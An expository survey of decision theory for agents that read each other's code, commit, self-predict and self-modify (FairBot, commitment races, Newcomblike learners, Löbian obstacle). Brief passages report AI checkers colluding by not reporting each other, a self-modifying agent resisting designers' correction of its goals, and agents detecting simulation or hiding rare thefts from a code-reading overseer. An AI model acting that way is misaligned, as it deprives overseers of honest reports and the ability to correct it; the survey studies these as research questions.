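*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) notes that J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had already described programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Barasz and colleagues call such a program CliqueBot and point out that its cooperation is fragile, because two CliqueBots that do the same thing but differ by a single space will defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would then have to decide in advance which ones to trust.

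A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does. If both programs do this, each run starts another and neither program finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this endless loop with a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does what the opponent does against it. If that probability is 5 per cent, the chain averages 20 runs. When two such programs meet, the last run in the chain cooperates, and every earlier run copies it.

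An opponent that cooperates with probability c against this program meets cooperation with probability 0.05 + 0.95c. Its average payoff is therefore

2 × (0.05 + 0.95c) + (1 − c) = 1.1 + 0.9c,

so it does best by always cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider such programs relatively robust because they treat two opponents that act the same in the same way, however their authors wrote them.

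### Cooperation by proof

A program can also reason about its opponent without running it. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so no opponent can exploit it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Mutual defection seems just as consistent, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, but Löb's theorem, a result in provability logic, implies that they cooperate. By this theorem, if PA proves "if X is provable, then X is true", then PA also proves X.

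The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that PA proves "if X is provable, then X is true", and add "X is false" to its axioms. The enlarged system proves that PA doesn't prove X. But PA fails to prove X exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that. "X is false" therefore contradicts PA, so PA proves X.

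For two FairBots, let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof of A, and FairBot 1 cooperates if it finds a proof of B. PA can prove both of these facts from the programs' code.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable. Both programs then find the proofs they need, so A and B are true.
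3. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

The two programs can have different text and use different programming languages. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as the systems share enough arithmetic. The argument also works for programs that check only proofs up to a sufficiently large length.

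FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault. They imagine someone with a cold who would spread it by going out. The virus could have made this person much sicker, so the two are in a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates. Yet nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

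Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for this second proof in PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. The extra test is necessary because, as Barasz and colleagues prove, a program of this kind that checks only how its opponent will treat it can't cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with unconditional cooperators.

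No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues also describe cautious versions of FairBot that need ever stronger assumptions before they cooperate. Any program of this kind that defects against unconditional defectors will fail to reach cooperation with the most cautious versions. On whether their results mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, they write, "In a word, no, not yet." Their programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of code and possibly enormous amounts of computing time.

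A program's default also matters. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a suspicious program, which defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate, meets a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Both check all proofs up to the same length. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of equal length, so the two programs must do opposite things. The suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect. It gets 3 and the trusting program gets 0, although they are equally good at finding proofs.

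### What the others can see

These agreements work only if each side can tell what the other will do. Suppose every program a player might submit has a lookalike that the opponent can't distinguish from it but that acts differently. The player can then replace a cooperative program with a lookalike that defects, and the opponent will respond exactly as before. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always do this, and neither randomises over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game without randomising. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that both players defect.

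Testing a program on sample inputs gives only limited protection, because the program could behave differently on other inputs. In their simulations, Duclaux and colleagues find that greater transparency increases both the amount of cooperation that equilibria can support and the amount that emerges as successful programs become more common. They also warn that AI systems used to check one another's work might cooperate by failing to report each other.

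Perfect self-modification removes the problem of lookalikes, because anyone who looks at the agent sees its real policy. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* deals with a different obstacle: the parties may have private information about their situation. It considers agents that can commit to revealing this information conditionally, and gives conditions under which they can then reach efficient agreements.

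### Too many agreements

In economics, a "folk theorem" shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves one for games in which each player chooses a commitment device, which selects an act according to the device the other player has chosen. A player can also play the game without committing. For any two-player game with finitely many acts, there is a set of devices with which every average result the players could reach together can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to hold its payoff down.

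The devices respond to each other rather than directly to each other's acts, because commitments could otherwise contradict one another. If two shops both advertise that they will sell for $50 less than any competitor, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player's promise to do the same as the other contradicts the other's promise to do the opposite. Kalai and colleagues therefore allow only devices that give a definite act in response to every device the other player might choose.

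Their theorem covers more results than Tennenholtz's because the players can share a lottery. Suppose two people can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that person gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. When each fights independently with probability f, each averages 10f − 8f², which is never more than 3.125. If they could toss a coin to decide which of them fights, they would average 5 each.

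The players can toss the coin themselves. Each picks a random number between 0 and 1 and includes it in their device. The devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. One player fights if it is below 0.5, and the other fights if it is above. Neither player can change the odds by choosing a particular number, because the other player's number is random. A player who submits a device with a different agreement faces an opponent who fights, and gets at most 2.

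Many agreements are possible, so the players still have to settle on the same one. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts. Each can sign any contract, but the sale goes ahead only if both sign the same one. People usually talk first to agree on a contract, and it is hard to see how they would pick the same one without communicating, even though each would happily sign whichever one the other had signed. Agents capable of perfect self-modification face the same problem, since they can keep any agreement but still have to settle on one.

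### When both drivers can lock in a policy

The difficulty is worse when the parties want different agreements. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or go straight. The table gives the first driver's payoff first.

| | Second driver yields | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver yields | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| First driver goes straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

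Each driver wants to go straight if the other will yield, and to yield if the other will go straight. If neither can read or influence the other, they are in equilibrium when each yields with probability 2/3. Going straight and yielding then both have an average payoff of about 2.67, and the drivers crash one time in nine.

Now suppose only one driver can modify itself perfectly. It installs a policy of always going straight, and the other driver sees this and yields. The first driver gets 4, the highest payoff in the table, as the earlier proof implies. The other driver gets 2, and would have been better off unable to read the policy, because the first driver would then have had no reason to install it.

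If both drivers have this power and must use it at the same moment, each can either commit to going straight or wait and respond to what the other does. If both wait, they play the original game and average 2.67.

| | Second driver waits | Second driver locks in |
|---|---|---|
| First driver waits | 2.67, 2.67 | 2, 4 |
| First driver locks in | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Choosing whether to lock in is another game of Chicken. When neither driver has an advantage, each locks in with probability 0.4 and gets an average payoff of 2.4. They now crash 20 per cent of the time, because sometimes both lock in and sometimes both wait and then fail to yield. Both would be better off if neither could modify itself. Letting them commit in advance to whether they lock in would only recreate the problem one level up.

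Drivers can do better with policies that respond to each other's text. If both install "yield to an identical policy, otherwise go straight", they get 3 each, and a driver who installs anything else gets at most 2. But one driver might prefer a text under which, when the policies are identical, it goes straight and the other yields. If the two drivers install different texts, the policies don't match, so the drivers crash and get 0 each, even though each policy could be part of an equilibrium.

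### Threats and races to commit

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a similar contest between two people on a desert island who can't hide their dispositions from each other. One has a bomb that could destroy the island, and becomes a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out their threats. By threatening to set off the bomb, the threat-fulfiller can make the other person work for them, as long as the victim's life remains worth living. The victim can escape by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. A further threat would then gain the threat-fulfiller nothing, and carrying it out would kill them both.

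Each change makes sense if the other person will see it and respond. But if one person becomes a threat-fulfiller and the other a threat-ignorer before either notices the other's change, and the threat-fulfiller then makes a threat, the island blows up. So each has reason to change first.

Kokotajlo (2019) calls this kind of contest a commitment race in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, which considers agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts. Such agents don't care whether their present options result from someone's past malice, so they give in to anyone who has already made resisting worse than giving in. Kokotajlo explains that this gives them a reason to commit as early as possible, and that committing too soon can lead to disaster. A driver who commits one second before the other gets 4 instead of 2, but may have to do so before learning whether the other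 driver is able to yield.

Updateless choice doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose an updateless driver thinks that some opponents will read its policy and respond, while the rest will go straight whatever it does. If its policy is to yield to anyone who has committed to going straight, the opponents who read it will commit too, so it always gets 2. If its policy is to go straight regardless, it gets 4 against those who respond and 0 against the rest. Going straight is therefore better if it thinks more than half of its opponents will respond. If two updateless drivers both believe this, they will crash, even though each has chosen the best policy by its own beliefs.

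One proposed solution is a compulsory delay. Agents announce their commitments, but these don't become binding until a waiting period ends. Each agent then confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that choice depend on what the others have done. Two drivers who had both announced they would go straight would have time to notice the conflict. The agents would need some way to enforce the delay, and they might start a new race to decide last.

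Another proposal is to choose a policy that gives others no reason to be stubborn. A driver who always yields to stubborn opponents rewards them for being stubborn. Suppose the driver instead always yields to opponents whose policy is to yield, but yields to stubborn ones only 70 per cent of the time. A stubborn opponent then averages 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, which is less than the 3 it would get by yielding. An opponent who reads this policy and can still change its own does best by yielding.

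The policy does worse than yielding against an opponent that can't change. The driver averages 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 instead of 2, and the two drivers crash 30 per cent of the time. The policy also assumes that 3 each is the right target. This looks fair in Chicken because the drivers' positions are the same, but in most negotiations people can disagree about what is fair. Two agents that each punish the other for asking too much may then both lose, even though neither was trying to exploit the other. Barasz and colleagues similarly find that programs like FairBot turn other games into bargaining problems without providing a way to resolve them.

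### When others can see what an agent wants

An agent can also influence others by changing what it wants. It still chooses the best act at every moment, but by different standards, like the central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Kalai and colleagues mention a large economic literature on delegation, in which people benefit by appointing agents who will act differently than they would.

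Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity they make. If both maximise profit, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Now suppose one firm visibly appoints a manager who values every unit sold at 3 more than its price. This manager makes 6 units. The other firm anticipates this and makes only 3, so the price is 3. The firm with the manager earns 18 and the other earns 9.

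If both firms choose managers in this way, each does best with one who adds 2.4 to the value of a unit. Each firm then makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52, less than the 16 each would earn if both had ordinary managers, who care only about profit. But a firm that kept an ordinary manager would earn only 10.24 against a rival that did not. As in Chicken, both sides end up worse off when both have a power that would help either one alone.

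In *What to Maximize if You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove much more generally that when others can observe an agent's preferences, in almost every game the agent can do better by its true payoffs if its preferences depart from them in some way. An agent that is already choosing its best act loses almost nothing by moving slightly away from it, because its payoff is flat at its peak. But the change in its preferences also shifts what the others do, and even a small shift usually has a noticeable effect on its payoff, which the agent can make a gain by choosing the direction of the change. If agents with higher true payoffs become more common over time, agents that simply maximise their true payoffs will therefore usually not take over.

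### Agents that predict themselves

Two agents may cooperate without reading any code if each believes that the other reasons in the same way. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study Bayesian agents that predict their own acts along with everything else. Each hypothesis an agent considers describes a whole world, including the agent itself. The agent can therefore treat its own act as evidence about what similar agents will do, and it chooses by EDT. But unmodified CDT agents defect even against their own copies.

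In one example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round, so they have no reason to build a reputation. Neither knows that they are identical. Each starts with some probability that the other has exactly the same policy, and otherwise assumes the other's policy is unrelated to its own. An agent gives up 1 point by cooperating, but if the other is a copy, this choice is evidence that the other will cooperate too, which is worth 2 points to the agent. It therefore cooperates once it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other is a copy.

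Suppose α is 0.2, and each agent thinks that an unrelated policy has a 10 per cent chance of always defecting, and otherwise is equally likely to cooperate or defect in each of the first few rounds. At first, both defect. An unrelated policy would match three defections in a row with probability 0.1 + 0.9/8, or about 0.21. After three rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy has therefore risen to

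0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2125) = 0.54.

From the fourth round on, both cooperate. With α = 0.05, the probability they assign to facing a copy would never rise much above 34 per cent, and they would defect for ever. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should start with a fairly high α, because a world with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents.

They also prove a more general theorem about endless games in which everyone sees all past acts and knows their own payoffs. It assumes that each agent gives some probability to the world it is really in, including the agents in it, and doesn't rule out any act in advance. If the agents choose their best responses under EDT, their predictions eventually become almost exactly right, and each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs. The theorem allows cooperation that isn't a normal equilibrium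 of the game but doesn't guarantee it, since the pair with α = 0.05 also satisfies the theorem.

The assumption about the agents' beliefs is demanding because each agent must consider worlds in which the others reason about it in the same way. If one agent's hypotheses leave out another's policy, adding that policy can change the first agent's best response. The second agent's hypotheses may then leave out this new response. Meulemans and colleagues prove that idealised agents can have beliefs broad enough to avoid this problem.

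Experience also doesn't test everything the agents believe. Two agents that always cooperate never find out what would have happened if one had defected. Each may be sure the other would have defected too, while a defender of CDT would say a lone defector would have got 3. In another example, agents without any evidential reasoning also learn to cooperate, because they give enough probability to a world in which their own act causes the other player's. That belief is false, but as long as both cooperate, nothing they see contradicts it.

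## Agents that learn, know themselves imperfectly or modify themselves imperfectly

Two agents that always cooperate can both be wrong about what would happen if one of them defected, because neither ever tries it. A single agent can be wrong in a similar way about a much easier choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. In a part of *Embedded Agency* that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published online, Demski and Garrabrant show how the agent can take the $5 without making any logical mistake.

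### Agents that know what they will do

A perfect Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth. If it knows its own program and its situation, its choice follows from them, so it knows what it will do before it does it. Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the $5. To work out what the $10 is worth under EDT, it needs the probability of each outcome given that it takes the $10:

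P(outcome | takes $10) = P(outcome and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0.

This division has no answer, so the agent can't discover that the $10 would have been better. CDT avoids the division if somebody has already told the agent what each act would cause. But the hard part is working out what each act would cause, and an agent that is part of the world has to do that for itself.

An agent that relies on proofs can get a definite answer that is wrong in practice. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and it searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one sum and taking the $10 leads to a smaller one. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Such a proof can exist, even though it seems impossible. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

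1. Suppose that P is provable. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own axioms are enough to prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

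Thinking longer doesn't help, because the proof is valid and P is true. A different agent could check proofs from shortest to longest and accept the first that ranks the two notes. It would take the $10 here, since there is a short proof that each note is worth its face value. But misleading proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated enough world the agent would find a misleading proof first.

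One repair is for the agent to stay slightly unsure of what it will do, for example because it can't be certain that its hardware works. But it may then have absurd expectations about unlikely actions, instead of none. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It treats turning right as a sign of malfunction, so it always turns left, whatever is on the right.

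A stronger repair is for the agent to try every act now and then, at moments it can't predict. For example, it could do something else whenever it becomes too sure of its next act. It would then learn from experience what a $10 note is worth. The experiments lower its earnings slightly: an agent that takes the $5 one time in a hundred averages $9.95 instead of $10. They can also mislead an agent that others can read. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If it steals only in rare, random experiments, the interviewer may be unable to foresee the theft, or may forgive it as an oddity. Stealing will then seem worthwhile, because the experiments measure what a theft is worth to an otherwise honest guard. But an agent whose normal policy was to steal wouldn't get the job.

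An agent's uncertainty about itself can also lead to a worse outcome when nobody else is involved. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) develops a version of AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, that predicts its own acts as well as everything else and plans one step at a time. It never gives any act probability zero, so it never divides by zero. In one example, an agent wants to reach another island and can easily swim there, but after jumping in it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 1, staying put 0 and drowning −100. The agent jumps only if it thinks the chance that it will choose to drown is below 1/101, or about 1 per cent. With more doubt than that, it stays put and never learns that it would have swum.

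The agent could avoid this by planning both steps together and assuming that it will carry them out. But it could not then learn that something, such as radiation in a damaged nuclear plant, was interfering with its choices. Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent that trusts itself enough does almost as well as possible, but has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated.

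### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

Many learning programs make the security guard's mistake. A value-based learner estimates how much reward each act will bring in each state, adjusts its estimates after every reward, and mostly takes the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues study how such learners behave in a Newcomblike decision process, where rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its act.

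In one version of Newcomb's problem, a learner starts by taking one box half the time. It averages 5 when it takes one box and 10 when it takes both, so it begins to take both more often. By the time it takes one box only a tenth of the time, these averages have fallen to 1 and 6, but taking both still earns 5 more. The learner ends up taking both almost every time and earning about 5, down from an average of 7.5 at the start.

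Bell and colleagues consider a learner that keeps trying every act, takes the act it estimates to be best with a probability that approaches 1, and forms accurate estimates if its policy settles down. They prove that if the policy settles down, the final policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it uses is still best once the policy is taken as given. Otherwise, accurate estimates would show that another act was better, and the learner would move towards it. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, so the learner can't settle on the optimal policy.

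They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment is continuous, meaning that a small change in the policy makes only a small difference to rewards and to what happens next. Hoang's ten-box predictor can leave an agent without a ratifiable policy only because the predictor has a sharp cut-off. But a ratifiable policy may be a poor one. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent that follows the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing B is ratifiable, because an agent that chose A once would get nothing, but a learner that settled on B would earn half of what it could by always choosing A.

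Some learners never settle at all. In Bell and colleagues' version of the story about Death in Damascus, Death knows the man's policy and chooses a city at random with the same probabilities. The man gets 10 if they end up in different cities and nothing otherwise. If he goes to Damascus with probability d, he averages

20 × d × (1 − d),

which is highest at d = 0.5, where it equals 5. This is also the only ratifiable policy. But a common kind of learner, called ε-greedy, takes the best-looking act except in a small share ε of cases, so it never chooses evenly between the cities. If ε is 1 per cent, it goes to Damascus 99 per cent of the time until its estimates show that Death is usually there, then goes to Aleppo 99 per cent of the time, and so on. Over many years it may visit the two cities equally often. But Death knows its current policy, so it averages only about 0.2.

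Softmax learners do better here because they randomise smoothly, giving more probability to acts with higher estimated values and randomising less over time. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which the man still gets 5 if Death finds him in Aleppo. The best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability two-thirds. The learners reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

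But softmax learners can also fail to settle. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability, and they prove that a softmax learner almost surely never settles in it. When the learner gets close to this policy, its own estimates tend to push it away again.

The same problem seems to arise in rock-paper-scissors when the opponent chooses each move with the same probabilities as the agent does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The best policy is to play the same move every time, because every round is then a draw. But an agent that always plays rock learns that paper would win, so it switches to paper, and later to scissors. Choosing each move with equal probability is ratifiable, but loses 3 a round on average. In the simulations, the learners kept switching between moves, and ε-greedy learners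 took longer and longer over each cycle. Bell and colleagues believe that neither kind of learner ever settles, but haven't proved it.

A learner could avoid these problems by estimating the value of whole policies instead of acts. In Newcomb's problem, it would find that always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. It would then follow the optimal policy without modifying itself. Bell and colleagues mention early work on such learners, but don't know how practical they are. One difficulty is the number of policies. With ten states and two acts in each, a learner that values acts needs 20 estimates, but there are 1,024 policies to value even without randomising.

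### Responding to what an agent would have done

Value-based learners can learn to take one box if the predictor foresees each choice rather than only the policy. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, programmed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor trains a copy of the agent on the same experience and runs the copy to see which boxes it takes. Standard learners soon took only the opaque box. If the copy matches the agent even when the agent is exploring, a learner that tries taking both boxes finds the opaque one empty. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows how often the agent explores but not when, so a learner that nearly always takes one box will usually find the opaque box full when it takes both.

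Another of Alexander and colleagues' environments is much harder for these learners. The agent moves through a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, it gets a reward of 1 for pressing it and −1 for not pressing it. In a room without one, the agent's actions don't affect its reward. Instead, the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button, and gives it −1 if it would press and 1 if it wouldn't. An agent that always presses averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, while one that never presses averages 0.5.

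Pressing is the better act in every room where it is possible, so the policy of never pressing isn't ratifiable. A value-based learner also can't connect the rewards in the other rooms with its habit of pressing. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learners for 100,000 steps, five times each, and all four lost points on average. They then tested the learners on 25 environments that respond to hypothetical acts. Each environment also had a version with the rewards reversed, so an agent that ignored its surroundings would score 0.

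| Learner | Average reward with the button | Score on the whole set | Score with a "reality check" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.45 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | −0.47 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | −0.50 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO | −0.24 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The reality check in the last column is a change to the agent's program. Before acting, the agent reviews its record of past acts and checks whether it would have done each of them. If it finds one that it wouldn't have done, it concludes that it is in a simulation and repeats a single act from then on. In real life, the record always matches, so the agent behaves as it would without the change. The change affects only what the agent would do in situations that can't happen to it, yet all four learners scored higher. Alexander and colleagues suggest that the scores rose because the environments become easier to predict when the simulated agent keeps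 doing the same thing.

Doing well on this set of environments doesn't seem to require much self-knowledge. A simple rule scored 0.76, more than any of the learners, by taking the first act that had never led to punishment after the current observation. Alexander and colleagues say they chose the environments because they were theoretically interesting, and that someone could also design environments in which the reality check does harm.

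### Errors that grow through self-modification

A learner that could install any policy would still have to choose a good one. Everitt and colleagues prove that a perfect maximiser makes only harmless changes to itself if nobody can look inside it, it foresees the effects of each change, and it judges those effects by its present goals. They show that the last two conditions are both needed by comparing three kinds of agent.

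Hedonistic agents rate the future by whatever utility function they will have at the time. Suppose utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and each step counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. The highest possible total is then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A hedonistic agent that can give itself a utility function that is always 1 expects the full 10 whatever happens in the world, so no other choice is better by its own standard. The earlier chess program that replaced its goal of winning was hedonistic in this sense.

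Ignorant agents judge the future by their present goals, but predict it as if they would keep their present policy. Every modification therefore looks equally good to them. They might damage their own circuits or install a useless policy, because they don't expect the change to affect what they do later.

Realistic agents meet both conditions. If such an agent considers a new policy that would lead it to act worse than its present one after some possible observation, it foresees the loss, judges it by its present goals, and finds that keeping its present policy is better. The same argument applies to each later change, so an agent that starts with an optimal policy will adopt only policies that are just as good in the situations it reaches.

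This is harmless only by the agent's own standard. If its designers gave it the wrong goals, it will resist their attempts to correct them. It may also stop exploring because each experiment looks like a small loss, even though it may need those experiments to learn what its acts are worth. The theorem covers only situations that the agent reaches, so the agent could act badly in others after modifying its policy. That matters to the agent only if others can observe it. For example, a country that deters attacks by being ready to retaliate depends on what it would do in a situation that may never arise.

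The theorem also requires the agent to choose perfectly. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose first choice, including its choice of a new policy, may fall short of the best by up to ε in total expected utility. If γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, a loss that begins at step t has only γ^(t−1) of its full weight at the start. The agent could therefore accept a policy that would lose as much as

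ε/γ^(t−1)

from step t onwards, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, for example, it might install a policy that works perfectly for 44 steps and then loses about 1. From the start, this loss looks no bigger than 0.01.

Other imperfections don't get worse in this way. The table gives upper limits on what the agent can lose from each step onwards, compared with the best it could do from there, when γ is 0.9 and each error is 0.01.

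| Imperfection | From step 1 | From step 45 | From step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly imperfect choices | 0.01 | 1.03 | 10 |
| Slightly wrong utility function | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slightly wrong probabilities | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The loss of an agent that discounts the future slightly too heavily also has a fixed limit. These agents still maximise perfectly, though by slightly wrong standards, so they have no reason to install a policy that does worse by those standards. An agent that chooses imperfectly has the smallest possible loss at first, but by step 67 it could be losing everything. Without the power to modify itself, the same agent would never fall more than 0.01 short of the best it could do.

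Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases. Even then, designers who really care less about later steps have little to worry about, because the loss as seen from the start is never more than ε. But designers often use discounting only to make the calculations manageable, and they would still mind if the agent later became useless.

### Checking a change before making it

It would help if the agent could test each new policy before adopting it, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program, called a gate, must accept or reject every proposed change in finite time, and the present agent scores 0 on some task. Someone proposes a successor that runs the gate on its own code, then scores 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a change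 that is no improvement or rejects one that is.

This is much like Fallenstein's "evil" problem, with a gate in place of a decision theory. Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help. If a randomised gate were wrong at most a third of the time, another program could work through every possible sequence of tosses, give the more likely verdict, and so be a gate that was always right. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can reliably do even the easier task of finding one improvement in every list that contains one.

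A gate can be reliable if there are only finitely many proposals and it runs each for a limited time, but it is then reliable only about scores on that limited test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise the test score and lower the true one, so an agent that accepted them all would seem to improve while getting worse.

A cautious agent could accept only changes that it can prove are good, even if that means rejecting some improvements. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which Everitt and colleagues discuss, rewrites its own code only when it has such a proof. An agent like this may easily approve a simple policy such as "take one box", because it can see in advance what the policy will do, but a successor that will think for itself is much harder to approve.

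If the successor is as capable as the agent, the agent usually can't foresee all its acts without doing all its thinking first. It needs a general argument instead. For example, if the successor will perform an act only after proving it safe, the agent would like to conclude that everything it does will be safe. Suppose both use the same axioms. For each act, the agent then has to prove:

If these axioms prove that the act is safe, the act is safe.

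If an agent's axioms prove that an act is safe whenever they prove it safe, then by Löb's theorem they also prove that the act is safe. An agent that could prove this conditional for every act would therefore prove every act safe, including the dangerous ones. So an agent whose axioms prove only true things can't fully vouch for a successor that uses the same axioms. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. It is closely related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes as a special case of Löb's theorem.

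The agent could vouch for a successor that uses weaker axioms, but each generation could then prove less than the one before. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) instead considers approximate trust over a limited period, and concludes that such obstacles limit self-improvement but do not make it impossible.

### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this to ask when an agent that maximises expected utility will want to leave its later self unchanged. They say that properties "tile" if an agent that has them doesn't want to change them. CDT doesn't tile, because an agent that follows it would turn itself into a one-boxer before the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

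Two versions of updateless decision theory (UDT) differ in what the agent chooses. Under UDT 1.1, it chooses a whole policy at once. Under UDT 1.0, it considers only its present observation and picks the response that looks best by its original probabilities. Suppose an agent presses a green or a red button on each of two turns. It always knows which turn it is on, but by the second turn it has forgotten its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Under UDT 1.1, it presses green both times. Under UDT 1.0, if it gives probability r to pressing red on the other turn, green has an expected value of $10 × (1 − r) and red has an expected value of $5 × r, so it presses red whenever r is above two-thirds.

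The first theorem is that an agent following UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its results depend only on its outward behaviour. Suppose one robot rewires itself and another only pretends to, but then acts exactly as the rewired robot does. Their outward behaviour is the same, so under this assumption they do equally well. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good counterpart that leaves the agent unchanged.

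This assumption excludes drnickbone's first problem if the predictor simulates an agent that never had a chance to modify itself. In that problem, the agent gains by changing itself to take both boxes, because the predictor simulates its original policy. If the original policy had been to take both, the opaque box would have been empty, even though the agent's outward behaviour would have been the same.

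Demski and colleagues don't find this theorem very satisfying, because an agent that chooses everything at once never has to trust a later decision. They want a result for an agent that can't predict what it will decide later. Their main theorem is therefore about UDT 1.0, and makes five assumptions:

1. Each modification changes the agent's response to one other observation, and can't lead to further modifications.
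2. Making such a change is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it when the agent would have responded in the new way anyway.
3. The agent expects that leaving the later response to its own calculation will be worth at least as much as the best combination of acts it can name now.
4. The later response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination.
5. The agent knows that it will still be following UDT 1.0, though not what it will do.

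Changing the later response can't be worth more than the best combination of a present act and a later response. By the third assumption, the agent expects calculating the best combination to do at least as well. The fourth and fifth assumptions imply that the calculation it will actually carry out gives the same response, so the agent never strictly prefers to change itself.

Demski and colleagues present these results as sketches and acknowledge their weaknesses. The fourth assumption rules out cases like the two buttons, where an agent following UDT 1.0 might want to switch to UDT 1.1. The third is especially strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent also has to assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities, which is hard to do without contradiction.

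Demski and colleagues also discuss agents that haven't had time to work out everything their beliefs imply. Such an agent's earliest beliefs may be almost arbitrary, which would make them a poor basis for updateless choice. The researchers would like the agent to use what it works out later, unless it has a good reason not to.

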